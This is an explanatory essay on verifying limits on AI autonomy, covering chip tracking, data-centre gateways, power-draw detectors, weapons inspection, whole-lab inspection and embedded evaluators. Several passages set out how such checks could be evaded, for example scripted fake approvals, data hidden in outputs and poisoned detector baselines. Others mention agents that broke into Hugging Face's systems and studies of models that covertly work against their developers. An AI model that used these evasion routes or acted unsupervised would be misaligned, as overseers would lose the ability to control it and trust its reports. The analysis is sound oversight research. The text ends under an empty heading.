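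The ratings are also approximate judgements, not the results of trials, and the 27 authors do not all endorse every claim in the report. For weapons, they concentrated on technical methods that could work at large scale and gave less attention to evidence from people and institutions, so a regime that relied heavily on whistleblowers might or might not rate higher than "limited".

For sceptics, the most useful part of the report is its explanation of why governing the use of AI is generally harder than governing its development. People use models in many places, on many kinds of equipment and for many purposes, so one rule rarely fits all of them. Checking use exposes more private and secret information than checking training does. A small amount of use can be enough to design a biological or cyber weapon, so monitors would have to examine a large share of all use. Most existing methods of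 proving that a model produced a given output run many times slower than the model itself.

All of these apply to an autonomy limit, and the small-use problem is the most awkward. An inspector who checks a random 1% of a company's computing will almost certainly find out if a tenth of its agents work unsupervised, but will probably miss a single unsupervised agent that breaks into a power company.

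The "yes" for data centres seems to answer the sceptics only in part, even though it covers running models as well as training them. Under that scheme, a company would file a plan in advance naming the model, the machines it would run on, the permitted subjects and the amount of computing allowed. Special hardware would then show whether the company had kept to the plan. The plan could include a run limit, or a cap on the total work done by agents. The approval rule doesn't fit naturally into it, because a person's decision happens outside the chips, and the hardware could record at most that some approval message arrived.

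The second set of ratings suggests that fewer cheaters can be caught. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) starts from a gap in existing rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Neither rule imposes duties based on the amount of inference. Ansari argues that much of a system's capability now comes from the inference stage, through longer reasoning, the software loop around an agent, and compression of models until they fit on consumer hardware.

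Ansari collected 20 mechanisms that could apply at that stage, for monitoring use, verifying claims about it and enforcing rules. Ansari scored each for readiness, from 1 for technology that a major provider already uses in production to 4 for an academic idea. Fifteen build on commercial technology already in production. Ansari then assessed the mechanisms against adversaries at three levels of capability in four roles: the developer, the deployer who runs the system, the user, and someone who modifies the model or builds software around it. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself.

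Ansari found that the 15 mechanisms are ready only when the deployer cooperates and the adversary is a user of low or medium capability. They suit a cloud provider that wants to catch a misbehaving customer. But the party that breaks an autonomy limit is usually the deployer, and the repair company would have been operating these mechanisms against itself.

Ansari's method has several weaknesses, which don't all bias the results in the same direction. A score of 1 covers only the technical parts of a mechanism, not whether a regulator could rely on it. The evidence comes from four vendors, so it may not describe the rest of the industry. Ansari assigned all 20 scores alone. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five, and was one step stricter on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit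 for near misses and 0.53 without it. With seven items, one more disagreement would have changed either figure considerably, and Ansari warns against reading much into them.

That check covered readiness, but the finding sceptics care about, that nothing works against a capable state, rests on Ansari's own judgement. It also concerns mechanisms one at a time. Harack and colleagues regard every verification tool as imperfect and recommend combining several so that each covers the others' weaknesses. A state that could fool any one of 20 checks might still fail to fool six at once. But combining checks probably wouldn't be enough if they all depend on the state operating its own machines honestly.

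### Weapons are the hardest case

Autonomous weapons can identify and attack targets with little or no human involvement. An autonomous drone carries its own chips and model, operates far from any data centre and belongs to an organisation that routinely keeps secrets. Two drones from the same production line may differ only in whether a pilot or software chooses the target. Even if an inspector took a drone apart and read all its code, the owner could install different code the next morning. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem.

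People have been proposing ways around this problem for more than a decade. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann, writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, suggested that armed forces keep records of how they use each weapon and open them to scrutiny later. A state would hand over a short code computed from each record at the time, and the code would no longer match if anyone later altered the record. The idea needs little new technology, but Harack and colleagues see practical problems. A device that stays in the field for months may not have room for the data, and if the armed forces store the data centrally, outsiders cannot be sure it came from the weapon. Scrutiny years after a war might still deter some abuses, though rival states may not trust a system with such a long delay.

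Another approach is to show that a weapon cannot run capable AI because its processor, memory or power supply is too small. This would have been more convincing before models began to shrink. If Ansari is right about compression, a processor that is too weak at inspection may be strong enough for a model that appears two years later.

Mittelsteadt's proposal is the most detailed. Earlier writers had assumed that an inspector would need to see all of a weapon's software, which no army would allow. Mittelsteadt proposed dividing the weapon into secret "quarantine zones" and transparent "verification zones". The inspector doesn't look inside the secret zones and assumes that AI controls everything in them. The firing mechanism goes in a transparent zone, where the inspector traces the source of its commands. The weapon passes if commands to fire can come only from a source the inspector can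 trace to a person, and fails if they could come from a secret zone. Inspectors could also look for AI chips and check which parts of the weapon they connect to. After the visit, a digital fingerprint of the approved code would expose later changes, and a sensor might detect unfamiliar software from the faint radiation that a working processor emits.

Mittelsteadt presented these as possibilities for engineers to investigate, and accepted that a state with enough will and money could find ways to deceive them. Better engineering of the weapon also would not solve a problem that Harack and colleagues point out, which is that an automated system elsewhere could send the command to fire. The weapon would pass inspection because its trigger would be connected to a radio, and everyone would assume a pilot was at the other end.

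Still, such a weapon would depend on its radio link, and an enemy could disable it by jamming the link. An inspection regime like Mittelsteadt's might therefore restrict weapons that keep choosing targets after losing contact with their owners, even if it could not prove that a human was at the other end of the link. That would limit autonomy, though more narrowly than campaigners want.

Armies may not accept even that. Harack and colleagues judge that it is technically possible to inspect the hardware or show that it cannot support autonomy. But an adversary could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to work out how to defeat it. States would need a way to prove a fact about a weapon without revealing its design, and such methods are still speculative for AI-enabled weapons.

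### What happened in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Its review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported binding rules, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a news release from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported for Reuters that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference ended with an agreement to spend two more years developing rules, but left open whether those rules would be binding.

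*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces changes to the text through the final night. Most states had wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three delegates had replaced the first with "elaborate" and deleted the second.

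The stalled Geneva talks are weak evidence that autonomy is too easy to hide. Neither Farge nor Løvold reports any state refusing a treaty because nobody could verify it. The talks stalled before that point, over whether to negotiate at all, and the obvious explanation is that large arms producers don't want to be bound. Doubts about verification may lie behind that reluctance, but they are also a respectable excuse for a state that is reluctant for other reasons. Even if diplomats had raised them, it would be hard to know how much they mattered. Harack and colleagues observe that the checks states are discussing are mostly weak, with each government applying its own reading of the rules to its own weapons and showing others very little.

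### Large-scale autonomy is harder to hide

The main reply to the sceptics is that they generalise from single devices to autonomy at every scale. A drone can do all its damage using only its onboard computer, but automated AI research needs a great many agents running for weeks or months, which requires chips, electricity, cooling and a building. The owner can hide what the agents are doing far more easily than the fact that something large is running. This is why people are interested in chip accounting, though whether it works has to be judged on its own evidence.

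Physical scale can show that adequate supervision was impossible, though it does not show whether anyone supervised the agents. Suppose a company's agents make a million changes a day to live systems. Reading them at three minutes each would take 50,000 hours, a full day's work for 6,250 people. If the company employs 300 engineers, they cannot be reading them all, whatever the approval log shows. The company would have to argue that nearly all the changes were too trivial for the rule to cover, and an inspector could test that claim by checking a sample.

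Sceptics fairly point out that an outsider who knows the size of a data centre does not know how many actions came out of it. Its chips might have spent the day training a model, or on long chains of reasoning that ended in a dozen actions, which 300 engineers can easily review. So an inspector can catch a company by comparing the amount of work with the number of staff only if the inspector has a reliable figure for the work. That requires either hardware that reports on itself or access to the company, and the company will resist both for the reasons Daley describes.

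The reply fails when the danger comes from a few actions. One agent that breaks into a network, or one drone that chooses a target, needs neither an unusual building nor an implausible number of supervisors. A small group running an open-weight model on a few machines would look like an ordinary customer to the electricity company.

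## The case for controlling computing hardware instead

Large-scale autonomy needs a building full of chips, and people who favour hardware controls would rather count those chips than judge how carefully an employee read something. Harack and colleagues explain that AI needs data, algorithms and compute, and that only compute is physical. Anyone can copy code in seconds, but only a few factories make new chips.

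Under such a scheme, inspectors would track chips from the factory to a declared data centre, then check that the chips do only the work the owner has declared. Even a perfect check there would miss chips that never arrived, so the checks are worth little unless the tracking works.

### From the factory to a declared site

The supply chain for AI chips depends on unusually few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. An inspectorate could therefore record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. If the tracking failed, governments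 could halt production by closing a small number of plants.

Chips that companies already own are harder to follow. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. What a cheater could do with undeclared or smuggled chips is a separate problem.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to check that a chip stays where its owner says it is. Inspectors could immediately start visiting to count the chips and install security cameras. Alternatively, the chip can answer signals from servers around the world, and the time each answer takes limits how far the chip can be from that server. This method doesn't require visits, but the chip must sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the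 key can fake the chip's location.

### The caps in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction, has written a full treaty based on chip tracking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit how many calculations a training run can use.

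| Training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve; only listed techniques allowed |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, more than 10²³ | Banned |

The ban starts at 10²⁴ training calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. It would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train.

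To make the caps enforceable, the draft requires owners to put any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared, monitored site within 120 days. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy any. The draft also provides for sanctions and stronger measures against violators.

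The figure of 16 fits the training caps. At a realistic pace, 16 such chips would reach 10²² calculations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A hobbyist or small firm could train small models without permission, while an unmonitored group of chips would take impractically long to train a banned one.

That margin would shrink as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year, so after two years 16 chips could do what took 144 at the start. The draft agreement therefore also bans research into more efficient training, which they say would normally be a bad idea but is necessary here. They describe their numbers as best guesses and accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

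For an autonomy limit, the larger gap is that the caps restrict training but not the running of finished models. By mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ threshold, and many of their developers had published the parameters. An agent can run on one of these models indefinitely without further training. Scher and colleagues thought this tolerable because it was not obvious that running the models of August 2025 could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. That assumption looked much weaker by September 2026, when Amodei described AI's part in building its successors. Scher and colleagues had foreseen this problem, writing that once a model can do much of the work of AI development, governments must control inference too, with more invasive measures.

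### Network taps and recomputed outputs

Suppose the chips are in a declared data centre whose owner says they run one finished model for customers and do nothing else. Inspectors want to test that claim without seeing the customers' data or the company's code.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending all traffic into and out of the building through a gateway. For each message, the gateway computes a hash, the kind of tamper-revealing code that Gubrud and Altmann proposed for weapons records. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the company keeps the messages. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the company must produce the matching messages in a secure facility, where software checks them without showing the contents to the inspectors. The sample can be small, because if one record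 in a thousand is false, 3,200 random picks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however many records there are.

A company could still try to smuggle data past the gateway by encoding it in the timing of messages or in their routing information. The gateway would therefore even out the timing and overwrite the spare routing fields with random numbers that the company and the inspectors generate jointly. The company also needs to know that the gateway isn't sending company secrets to the inspectors, so an optical splitter in the cable would give the company a copy of everything the inspectors receive. This would ease, though not remove, the fear of espionage that Daley describes.

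The gateway is only a specification so far. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. A working gateway would make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it would not detect the work itself. Someone would also have to watch the building for other connections.

A message that matches its hash might still come from a model that the company never declared. To rule this out, inspectors can run the declared model on the same input and compare the results. Harack and colleagues suggest choosing which outputs to recompute only after the company has committed to all of them, so that it cannot use the declared model just for the sample. Small irregularities in the hardware can make the same model produce slightly different text, so inspectors have to allow for some differences. A cheat could use that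 allowance to hide data in outputs that look like ordinary variation.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) measured how much hidden data could get past a test that estimates how likely the declared model was to have produced each output. On Qwen3-30B, an open-weight Chinese model, less than 0.5% of the information in the outputs could carry hidden data, with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that limit, stealing a one-terabyte model by hiding it in its own answers would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

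That is a strong result against theft, but stopping hidden training may require a much stronger one. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that recomputation alone would have to push the hidden share below 0.01%, about a fiftieth of the level in the Qwen test.

### Wiping memory and adding up the work

An operator might also keep a second, undeclared model in the memory of its servers. Inspectors could make this difficult by regularly ordering the servers to fill their memory with random-looking data. The data comes from a formula and a starting number that the inspectors choose, and it takes noticeable time to generate. The inspectors then request random pieces of it. A server that kept something else in memory must generate any missing piece before returning it, so it answers later than a server that stored all the data. Afterwards the operator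 reloads the declared model from an approved copy.

The wipe has to be nearly complete. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each holds 19,200 gigabytes, and the hidden model might take up only one gigabyte, so the check would have to cover more than 99.99% of the memory. The forum post estimates that wipes would have to happen every few minutes to block training, and its author thinks they may be impractical, partly because inspectors can't be sure how much memory a server has.

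Adding up the declared work seems more promising. Inspectors rerun a sample of it, measure how much computing it takes, and compare the total with the site's capacity. If declared work uses more than 95% of that capacity, less than 5% is left for anything else. They can make the same comparison for memory. When the author wrote the post, nobody had demonstrated any of these checks at the required accuracy. In a later note, the author expected prototypes of some within months and thought that recomputation and memory accounting would probably work.

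### Listening to the power supply

A chip draws current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it runs a trained one (inference). Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. Detection software then learned the patterns of idling and inference, which were permitted, and flagged anything that looked different.

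The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. A busy commercial data centre might produce many more false alarms.

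Learning only the permitted patterns has an advantage over learning what cheating looks like. Kimpson describes two earlier studies of the second approach. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97% accuracy on types of model their software had not seen, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine kinds of chip. But detection fell to as little as 43% against some unfamiliar disguises.

Kimpson's method has its own weak point, the recording of permitted work. If inspectors fail to record some of the work the company has declared, the alarm sounds almost constantly and they notice the mistake. If the company secretly trains a model while they are recording, the software learns to treat training as normal and doesn't raise the alarm. Contaminating about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm's sensitivity was enough to hide one of the disguised runs completely. Kimpson therefore recommends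 that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the system with training that closely resembles the permitted work.

The experiment covered one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. Nobody tried to adapt the disguises to evade the detector. A company serving dozens of models would also need to record permitted patterns for all of them, and nobody has tested how well the method works in that case. An alarm means only that the chip did something its owner had not declared, which might be harmless scientific computing. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions rather than directly to an accusation.

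### Slowing the cables

Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange large updates, while chips that answer questions send and receive little more than text. Inspectors could therefore hinder training by replacing fast cables with slow ones. Moving a 10-gigabyte update between racks takes about a fortieth of a second at 400 gigabytes a second, but nearly 28 hours at 100 kilobytes a second. Text would still get through, since a rack of about 100 chips receives only around 20 kilobytes a second, according to the forum post's estimate based on Google's volume of text.

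Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods. In their example, groups of 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to everything else. Inspectors would need to see and monitor the cables but not the company's code, and the equipment would need only minor changes to existing technology.

The method depends on training needing far more communication than inference. But training by scored attempts at tasks is mostly inference, which the slow cables allow. According to the post, such limits therefore probably wouldn't slow training much by themselves, and should be combined with one of the strict checks on outputs, memory or total work. Researchers may also invent training methods that need far less communication, possibly quickly with AI's help.

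### Features built into the chips

Some AI chips already have part of what inspectors would want. A feature called confidential computing lets a chip run a program in a sealed area and issue a signed statement of which program it ran. In principle, inspectors could use these statements to learn what every chip was doing without seeing the data.

Each side would rely on chips that someone else designed and built. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a hidden flaw could survive any inspection that left the chip usable. New features would also have to wait for new chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop features that would resist a capable state, and hope that owners could refit chips that are already tracked within one or two years.

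A secure processor beside the chip might be quicker to develop. Both would sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with the enclosure, and the processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the work its owner had declared. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, but they described most of the mechanisms in their report as years from use.

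Some proposals go further and would let inspectors switch chips off remotely. A government might reasonably fear that a rival would use that power in a crisis. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that several parties should have to agree before anyone uses a verification device for enforcement.

### Six layers instead of one

Baker and colleagues propose a concrete version of the combined checks that Harack and colleagues recommend, using six sources of evidence. Three are in the hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services. Each source, if fully developed, is meant to be enough to verify compliance without the others.

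Suppose each of the three hardware layers would miss a particular cheat 30% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But if they tend to fail for the same reason, such as the company falsifying the declarations that inspectors check everything against, the chance that all three miss it could be close to 30%. The benefit of using several layers therefore depends on how different they are. Baker and colleagues try to keep them separate by relying on different equipment and different people.

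Their scheme covers operations that use thousands of chips for months, so a small group with a few machines falls outside it. They warned in July 2025 that states could probably get round the hardware layers until engineers had built the missing pieces and tested them against attacks. The unfinished work included suitable taps and sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and small computing centres that rival states could jointly trust. Later work has filled in some of the detail, notably Kimpson's measurements and the gateway design, but neither was a trial in a working data centre.

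Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared sites. They reason that inspectors who cannot tell what the chips are doing can cut the power, which is simple when all the chips are in one building. That would certainly stop a breach, but it would also shut down any software that hospitals, banks and shops ran there, so a government would hesitate to do it on suspicion alone. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other had carried out its side.

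### The same checks applied to approval

Suppose every one of these checks worked perfectly and the repair company's data centre had them all. Then the company switches off human approval.

The company still passes every check, because the checks are meant to expose undeclared computing. It declared all of its computing but misreported what its employees did.

The gateway could provide some indirect evidence of whether people are approving the agents' changes. If employees work outside the data centre, each proposed change and each approval passes through the gateway with a timestamp. Approvals that regularly arrive a tenth of a second after the proposals did not come from a person. The company could make its script wait three minutes, but its agents would then be no faster than supervised ones, so the company would save only wages. That would remove much of the reason to cheat on an urgent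 job. The delay would matter less to a company running thousands of agents in parallel, and inspectors could not rely on the timing at all if the approval software ran inside the data centre.

The inference plan that Harack and colleagues would have companies file in advance comes closest to connecting hardware checks with a limit on autonomy. It identifies the model by a digital fingerprint. It can also set a budget of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, and cap the rounds of extra computation the model may use to work out an answer. Different users can have different allowances. Inspectors could keep the chips locked until they had approved the plan, run checks while the model is working, or compare a random sample of its recorded work with the plan afterwards.

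A regulator could use such a plan to limit how much work agents do. If a company may use only a billion tokens a day on its own AI research, its agents, supervised or not, cannot do more research than that much text allows. Starting a new agent when an old one reaches its limit would not get around the cap, because both would draw on the same budget.

The fingerprint would suit Amodei's proposed waiting period even better. Inspectors could confirm that a new model had not run on a company's research machines before day 60. They would find it harder to check the safety work that Anthropic permits during its own wait, unless the company did that work on separate machines with their own plan. Even then, someone would have to judge whether the work was really about safety.

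### Ten billion tokens and 500 employees

Hardware checks can also show how much text a company's agents produce, which is the figure an inspector was missing when comparing the agents' work with the size of the staff. Suppose the checks show that the models at a company with 500 employees generate 10 billion tokens a day. In English, a token is about three-quarters of a word. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours without a break covers 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens. All 500 employees together could read 80 million tokens a day, or 0.8% of the output, and reading all of it would take 62,500 people.

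The true share would be even lower, because employees have other work and checking a software change takes longer than reading a novel. If the company had told its regulator that people read everything its models wrote, this calculation would be enough to disprove the claim. But few laws would require people to read everything, and an approval rule would cover only consequential actions.

A company could reach 10 billion tokens a day innocently. Most of the text may go to customers, who read it themselves. A model that reasons at length can write thousands of tokens before it makes a one-line change, and agents write drafts that they later discard. The number of reviewers needed depends on how much of the text describes actions that need approval. If it is one token in 1,000, the company has 10 million tokens a day to review, which 63 full-time readers could manage. If it is one in 100, the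 company would need 625 readers, more than its entire staff.

A low ratio of model output to employees would not prove that people were checking the company's models either. If the models wrote only 50 million tokens a day, 500 employees could in theory read everything, but they might not be reading any of it.

The figure also needs to exclude what customers generate, or any large provider would fail the test. According to the forum post, Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month in 2025, or about 11 billion a minute. Separate inference plans for customer services and for the company's own agents would keep the two apart, if the company filed them honestly. The count must also include text that agents exchange inside the data centre. This text never passes through the gateway, so inspectors would have to estimate the total from the amount of computing.

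A regulator could reasonably use the ratio to decide which companies to question. A company whose ratio passed a set level would have to show which outputs led to consequential actions and who had reviewed them, much as the Amsterdam court required Uber to show what its two employees had contributed. Inspectors could check the company's answer about the outputs by sampling the recorded text. To check who had reviewed the outputs, they would need to see the approval records, which sit on ordinary servers the company controls, and question the employees named in them.

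## The case for inspecting organisations and people

An outsider can do little with approval records that the company controls, but an inspector who works in the building can compare them with the company's other records. When the repair company switched off human approval, an engineer edited a setting, and software companies usually keep a dated history of such edits showing who made them. Somebody probably asked for the change in a message. Leave records may also show that the employee named in the approval records was on holiday for one of the weeks when approval was switched off.

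People who favour this approach think that whether humans decide depends on the organisation, specifically on who may refuse an action, what that person sees first, and whether the work stops after a refusal. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues similarly about AI risk in general in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), saying that the way a company runs and supervises a model can matter as much as what the model is like. The paper argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

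### Whole-lab inspection

The most ambitious plan of this kind is "whole-lab inspection", which AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposed a week after the employees' open letter. The United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, examine the hardware and question staff about their work. They could also read, but not alter, internal messages, work logs, code and its history, and records of what ran on which chips.

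Companies already collect much of the information inspectors would need. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and save logs of their experiments to keep track of chips. They could open these records to inspectors mostly by granting permissions. Nobody could read all the records, so inspectors would direct AI agents to search them for possible violations. The agents could be the company's own or outside ones the inspectors trust, though outside ones seem better when the company is the suspect.

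To restrain automated AI research, inspectors would start with the computing jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are part of research into more capable models. They could also limit how long agents work alone, monitor how much compute goes to internal inference (running models for the company's own use), and stop AI systems from taking high-stakes actions such as starting a training run or authorising a release.

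Two of these are the run limit and the reserved list, and letting inspectors into the building fixes some of their weaknesses. A script that types "continue" every 59 minutes defeats a run limit if inspectors see only the log of inputs. With wider access, they could find the script in the repository, or keystroke records showing that nobody was typing. If an executive authorises a training run after reading two pages, inspectors can trace who chose the data and settings, and check whether that executive has ever sent a plan back with changes.

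Other questions need more than read-only access. To learn whether reviewers check the changes they approve, an inspector could add deliberately wrong changes to the review queue. If a moderately careful reviewer catches half of them, that reviewer would miss ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so ten misses in a row would be strong evidence that a reviewer approves changes without checking them. But inspectors with read-only access would need employees to insert the wrong changes and withdraw them before they reach a customer, and those employees might warn the reviewers. A treaty based on whole-lab inspection should probably give inspectors the right to run such tests.

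Inspectors also see only the sites that a government declares. AI Frontiers suggests that chip makers could hand over records of what they made and sold. Inspectors would compare these records with the compute at the declared projects, and use satellite images and electricity use as a further check. The plan would then depend on chip tracking, which it seemed to replace. Inspecting people adds a separate check, because a secret project needs researchers, and an inspector with last year's staff list can ask where anyone who has left works now.

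The commentary's precedent is nuclear arms control, in which Russian and American inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads by hand. Counting warheads reveals little about how to build them, but an AI laboratory's records contain most of what a rival would want to steal. AI Frontiers argues that states can steal these secrets even without inspections.

### Evaluators already inside the companies

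No government has inspectors with this kind of access, but two companies have tried something smaller by hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require certain redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

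For its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR relied on drafts, internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. A reviewer working this way depends on knowing what to ask for, and could miss a document that nobody thought to mention but that someone working in the building could come across.

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A comparison of three arrangements shows that the terms vary between assessors.

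| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| **Subject** | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception |
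| **What the host can keep out of the report** | Sensitive information, by requiring redactions | Confidential information, by requesting redactions; staff conversations that OpenAI has not formally confirmed, unless the team can establish the finding independently | Non-public information, by requesting redactions; all results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| **What the team can say about those limits** | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affected the conclusions, and when OpenAI refused to confirm something | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how limits affected the conclusions |

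At OpenAI, METR studies misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and the systems meant to detect such misbehaviour. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also let the company ask for publication to be delayed.

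Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's board committee on safety will receive the unredacted findings, but the public will learn nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An autonomy limit would most need to cover those models, because they are the most likely to be helping to build their successors.

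Other researchers objected to the limits on conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee outside an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Without access to Slack, an inspector looking for nominal approval would miss important evidence, since reviewers are more likely to complain to one another about their workload than to record it in a safety document.

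### What METR could measure at Anthropic

None of these assessors has the job of finding out whether a person approved a particular agent's actions. The nearest test of what insiders can learn about automated AI research is METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

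METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The main measurement was an index that combines scores on many standard tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

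These ranges would make it hard to enforce a law that capped the pace of progress. If the cap were 1.5 times the earlier rate, Anthropic's lawyers could point to several analyses that put the company under it. Compliance with an autonomy limit is a narrower question, such as whether an agent ran for more than an hour without human input, and someone with the logs could often answer it with a yes or a no. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature because they don't make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. An autonomy limit would force them to make at least one such claim.

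The study also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, which is ordinary audit work, and found a discrepancy that no outsider could have found. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the risk report, it allowed that the overall speed-up might plausibly be greater than that, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

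Readers could not check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing. That may satisfy people who already trust METR, but a rival government would have little reason to trust it and would not see the redacted evidence. Within one country the solution is simpler, because a legislature can demand the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena it.

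### Curated logs and the host's consent

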